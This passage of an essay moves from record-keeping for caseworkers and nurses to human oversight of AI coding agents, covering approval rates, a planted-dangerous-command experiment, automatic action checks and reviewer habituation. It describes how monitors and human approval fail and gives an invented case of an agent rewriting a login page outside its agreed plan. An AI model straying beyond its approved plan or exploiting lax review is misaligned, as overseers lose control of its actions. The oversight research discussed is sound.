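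If the profession kept the records, operators could choose the vocabulary, as the Iowa nurses did. In a related arrangement, pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of to the regulator that might penalise them. Such reports can explain things that no log contains, but they can't show how common a practice is, since people choose what to report. A profession may also be slow to publish what embarrasses it, and many caseworkers have no professional body strong enough to keep such records.

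Case notes offer a partial substitute. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) analysed notes from an agency in the American Midwest that serves about 900 families. Topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, revealed work that caseworkers did where legislation left gaps and beyond their job duties. Earlier ethnographic research at the same agency had missed some of this work. Written records can therefore reveal at least some articulation work without anyone timing it.

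But the agency's caseworkers share their notes with the parents' lawyers, the district attorney's office and the judge, and have guidelines on what to write about each family visit, so they are probably franker about an extra visit than about a rule they ignored. Saxena and colleagues would also like to use such notes to build better decision-support tools. These might well improve on risk scores that rely on a few administrative facts, but a caseworker who knows her notes will be used to build software has another reason to be careful what she puts in them.

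Finally, an employer can choose not to keep a record. This protects the tact and small deceptions that Bishop defends, and it takes no effort. It is the right choice for a nurse's opening remarks on the telephone but a bad one for the cleaner's hours, because the cleaner can't challenge a decision she never hears about.

Whether to record an adjustment should probably depend on what it changes. If it alters the facts about a person or the result they receive, it belongs in a file that the person can read, with a short reason. If it only affects how colleagues deal with one another, the employer should not record it. The employer can use samples of the records to improve the form, but managers should not use any of them to set the pace of work. That limit may be hard to keep when budgets shrink, so it would be safer to give the detailed logs to an appeals or audit office that doesn't manage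 the caseworkers.

An agency with 40 offices could test much of this by randomly assigning ten offices to each option for six months, with the fourth group keeping only the records that the law requires. Before and during the trial, investigators would ask a random sample of claimants about their circumstances and compare the answers with the entries. Full logging would look best if harmful adjustments fell and helpful ones survived. If the logs showed fewer changes over time while the entries still differed from what claimants said, caseworkers would have started making their adjustments before they typed anything. Sampling would be preferable if it found the same faulty questions and deterred fewer people from making useful adjustments. The profession's records would be worth keeping if they explained faults that the other methods missed. If every kind of record discouraged more good adjustments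 than bad ones, there would be a case for keeping very few records. With only ten offices per group, differences would have to be large to be convincing. The agency should also compare how often appeals succeed, and it should let claimants see the logs during the trial, since a log they can't see is unlikely to help them win an appeal.

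## Does the evidence carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its supervisor has to judge many steps, most of them harmless and a few impossible to undo, whereas a Polish counsellor had one profile to accept or change and a bail judge had one recommendation.

If each step in an agent's run has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake, independently of the others, a run of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Real mistakes aren't independent, because an agent that misreads the task at step three will build on the misreading until somebody stops it. Someone who checks only step 40 may find it reasonable because it follows from step 39.

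Most of the research is about programmers, who took up agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### A delete button

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers each supervise agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. They then asked the developers to diagram how they did it. One developer was adding a dashboard and a delete function. An invented version of that task shows where a developer's effort goes.

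Suppose a charity keeps its volunteers' details in a web application, and its developer wants an agent to add a delete button. She first writes down, in a project file, which software libraries the agent should use. She lets it read files and run tests without asking, but blocks its access to the live database. Then she asks for a plan. The agent proposes that the button erase a volunteer's whole record, including expenses that the charity must keep for its accounts, so she changes the plan to have the button hide the record instead. This is articulation work done in advance, like the nurse's talk with a patient the day before surgery.

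The agent reads 20 files and starts editing. She approves several commands without much thought, then notices that the agent is rewriting the login page, which wasn't in the plan, and stops it. She could correct it and let it carry on, but this doesn't always work. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

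The finished code passes its tests, but the charity's newsletter still goes to volunteers whose records she has deleted. She fixes this by hand and adds a line to the instruction file so that the next run avoids the mistake. Park and colleagues treat the manual fix and the improved instructions as separate stages of supervision, alongside planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing and teaching. Some developers also hand part of the supervision to other agents.

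Real tasks can take many rounds of prompting. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers working on 33 software issues sent an agent 269 prompts, about eight per issue, and were satisfied with the final result for 16 of the issues.

People do much of the repair to agents' code without leaving a comment. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) examined logging, the messages a program records about what it is doing, in 4,550 sets of changes that agents had proposed to 81 open-source projects. People made 72.5 per cent of the later repairs to logging, acting as "silent janitors" who fixed the problem without raising it in a review. People rarely gave agents instructions about logging in advance, and these were not very effective, since agents failed to comply with 67 per cent of constructive requests.

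Operators also have to keep a long project coherent. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study complained that an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Çögenli calls the effort of keeping such work usable "continuity labour", after studying 843 turns of conversation between an AI assistant and a founder developing a mobile application. Çögenli developed this idea while working with Claude, but developed a different idea from the same conversations while working with ChatGPT, so "continuity labour" is best treated as a suggestion.

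### What developers say they check

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's run. All used agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss confidential work.

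The developers put most of their effort into setting limits, planning with the agent and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had divided their projects into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. How closely the developers reviewed the result depended on its purpose. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

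Few had time to read everything, so they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and lists of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since a developer who asks for one correction may have to review the whole result again in case the agent changed something else. But each shortcut has a weakness. The charity's plan did not mention the login page, and its tests passed because nobody had written one for the newsletter. Skimming catches only mistakes that look odd at a glance.

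Trusting an agent on an unfamiliar subject is probably the riskiest way to rely on one. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Reading every line takes a lot of time and doesn't give much protection if the reader couldn't recognise a wrong one. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

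Interviews can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through, but they do suggest where a researcher should look for missed errors.

### How often users approve and interrupt

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent they describe. It published one set in February 2026 and another in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A "turn" is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

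| What Claude Code users do | Share | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a request for permission | 97% of requests | August |
| Reject a proposed plan | 39% of plans | August |
| Start with permission requests switched off | 25% of interactive sessions | August |
| Approve everything automatically | About 20% of sessions for newer users, over 40% for those with 750 sessions | February |
| Interrupt the agent | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | February |

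The February figures date from a time when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on several plans would instead start in "auto mode", in which other software checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous.

Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so the 97 per cent figure, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that users approve whatever the agent asks to do, though it can be read that way.

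Anthropic's experiment with planted errors is much better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. About 17 per cent rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

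The software missed 116, and the testers caught six of those. A person reviewing everything the software let through would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

However, the testers had none of their own work at risk and may have become bored faster than a developer would on a real project. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the software, which matters because software that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 but been unusable. Anthropic was using these results to promote auto mode, so an independent replication would be valuable.

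*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from other agents. It studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone normally reviews before they are accepted. The study covered 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people over seven months. Reviewers approved 28 per cent of these pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42 per cent in the latest tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human programmers' pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

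Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting their code as closely. Their argument is not very convincing, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on. The agents' code may have improved, and they did not measure its quality directly. The approval rate of 42 per cent is also not high, though most of the other late reviews only left comments without formally requesting changes.

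### Watching the whole run

Frequent approval can also mean that users are supervising the run as a whole instead of checking each step. Anthropic argued this in February, noting that experienced users approve more automatically and also interrupt more often. If so, the charity's developer loses little by approving commands quickly, provided she has read the plan carefully and stops the agent when it reaches the login page.

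A distinction that Faas and colleagues adopt from Baum and Laux supports the general idea. Someone who must approve every output is part of the process that produces it, whereas an overseer is outside the process and can correct or stop it. If a person routinely approves every request an agent makes, removing the requests takes away no oversight and may leave her more attention for the agent's run.

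The rise in interruptions is weaker support than it looks. Turns may be longer when the agent doesn't wait for approval, which gives users more time to interrupt each one. People who reach 750 sessions may also always have differed from those who gave up after ten. Many interruptions aren't corrections. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with context or corrections in about three turns out of 100. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

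Users reject 39 per cent of plans, which is more encouraging. Some may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach, but they were evidently reading it. The same people probably read plans carefully but approve commands with little scrutiny. Reading the plan carefully protects them from a bad plan, but not from an agent that departs from a good one, unless they notice in time or other software stops it.

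Anthropic's emphasis changed between the two posts. In February it suggested that experienced users were actively monitoring their agents, and in August that many users clicked through requests by reflex. Both claims can be true, but each supports letting agents run longer without asking for approval, which Anthropic also has a commercial interest in.

### What carries over from simpler tools

Bainbridge's account of people watching for rare events probably carries over best to AI agents. She would have expected the testers' falling catch rate. Auto mode also returns to manual approval if the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The operator therefore takes over when the automation has failed to find a way forward, and must then understand a run they may not have been following.

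Hidden adaptation carries over too. A record of approvals would miss a developer quietly fixing an agent's logging, just as it would miss the Polish counsellor choosing an answer to get the right profile. The conditions for effective oversight also apply. The developer who released code in an unfamiliar language had the power to reject it but may not have known enough to see why they should.

The hit rates from earlier experiments don't carry over to AI agents. A radiologist given a wrong suggestion had one image and one chance to grade it. A developer can run the code, restore an earlier version or ask for another attempt, and testing a delete button takes much less time than building one. This makes Bainbridge's "impossible task", checking a system that does the job better than the operator, more manageable. But developers will find it hard to follow the advice to judge a case before seeing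 the machine's answer, because a developer who wrote the code first would not need the agent. The nearest practical substitute is to decide how the feature should behave before asking for a plan.

Some of these advantages come from programming rather than from agents. Suppose an agent in a benefits office gathers wage records, corrects an entry and sends out a refusal. The caseworker has no set of tests to run, and reversing the refusal later won't undo the month the claimant spent without money. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, but that is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in its sample. Developers are unusually well placed to understand and undo what an agent does, so evidence from them may overstate how well other operators can oversee agents.

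*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) calls for better ways to verify agents' work and to measure how well people and agents interact. For oversight, the most useful measures would be the share of harmful runs that operators stop or repair before harm occurs and the share of sound runs they disrupt.

Researchers could give developers copies of their own projects and randomly assign each developer to approve every command, to watch the run and interrupt when they like, or to approve a plan and review the finished work. They would plant a serious fault at a known step in some runs and an unusual but harmless step in others. With 200 faulty runs in each group, the difference between catch rates of 15 and 30 per cent would have a standard error of about four percentage points. Engineers who did not know each developer's group would then search the finished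 code for faults that everyone had missed. If developers who watched the whole run caught more faults without stopping more harmless steps, frequent approval would be much less worrying. The experiment should last several weeks, since even attentive developers may get used to an agent that seldom fails.

Outside researchers would be the best people to run it. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company has begun a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The researchers would need to plant errors as well as study usage records.
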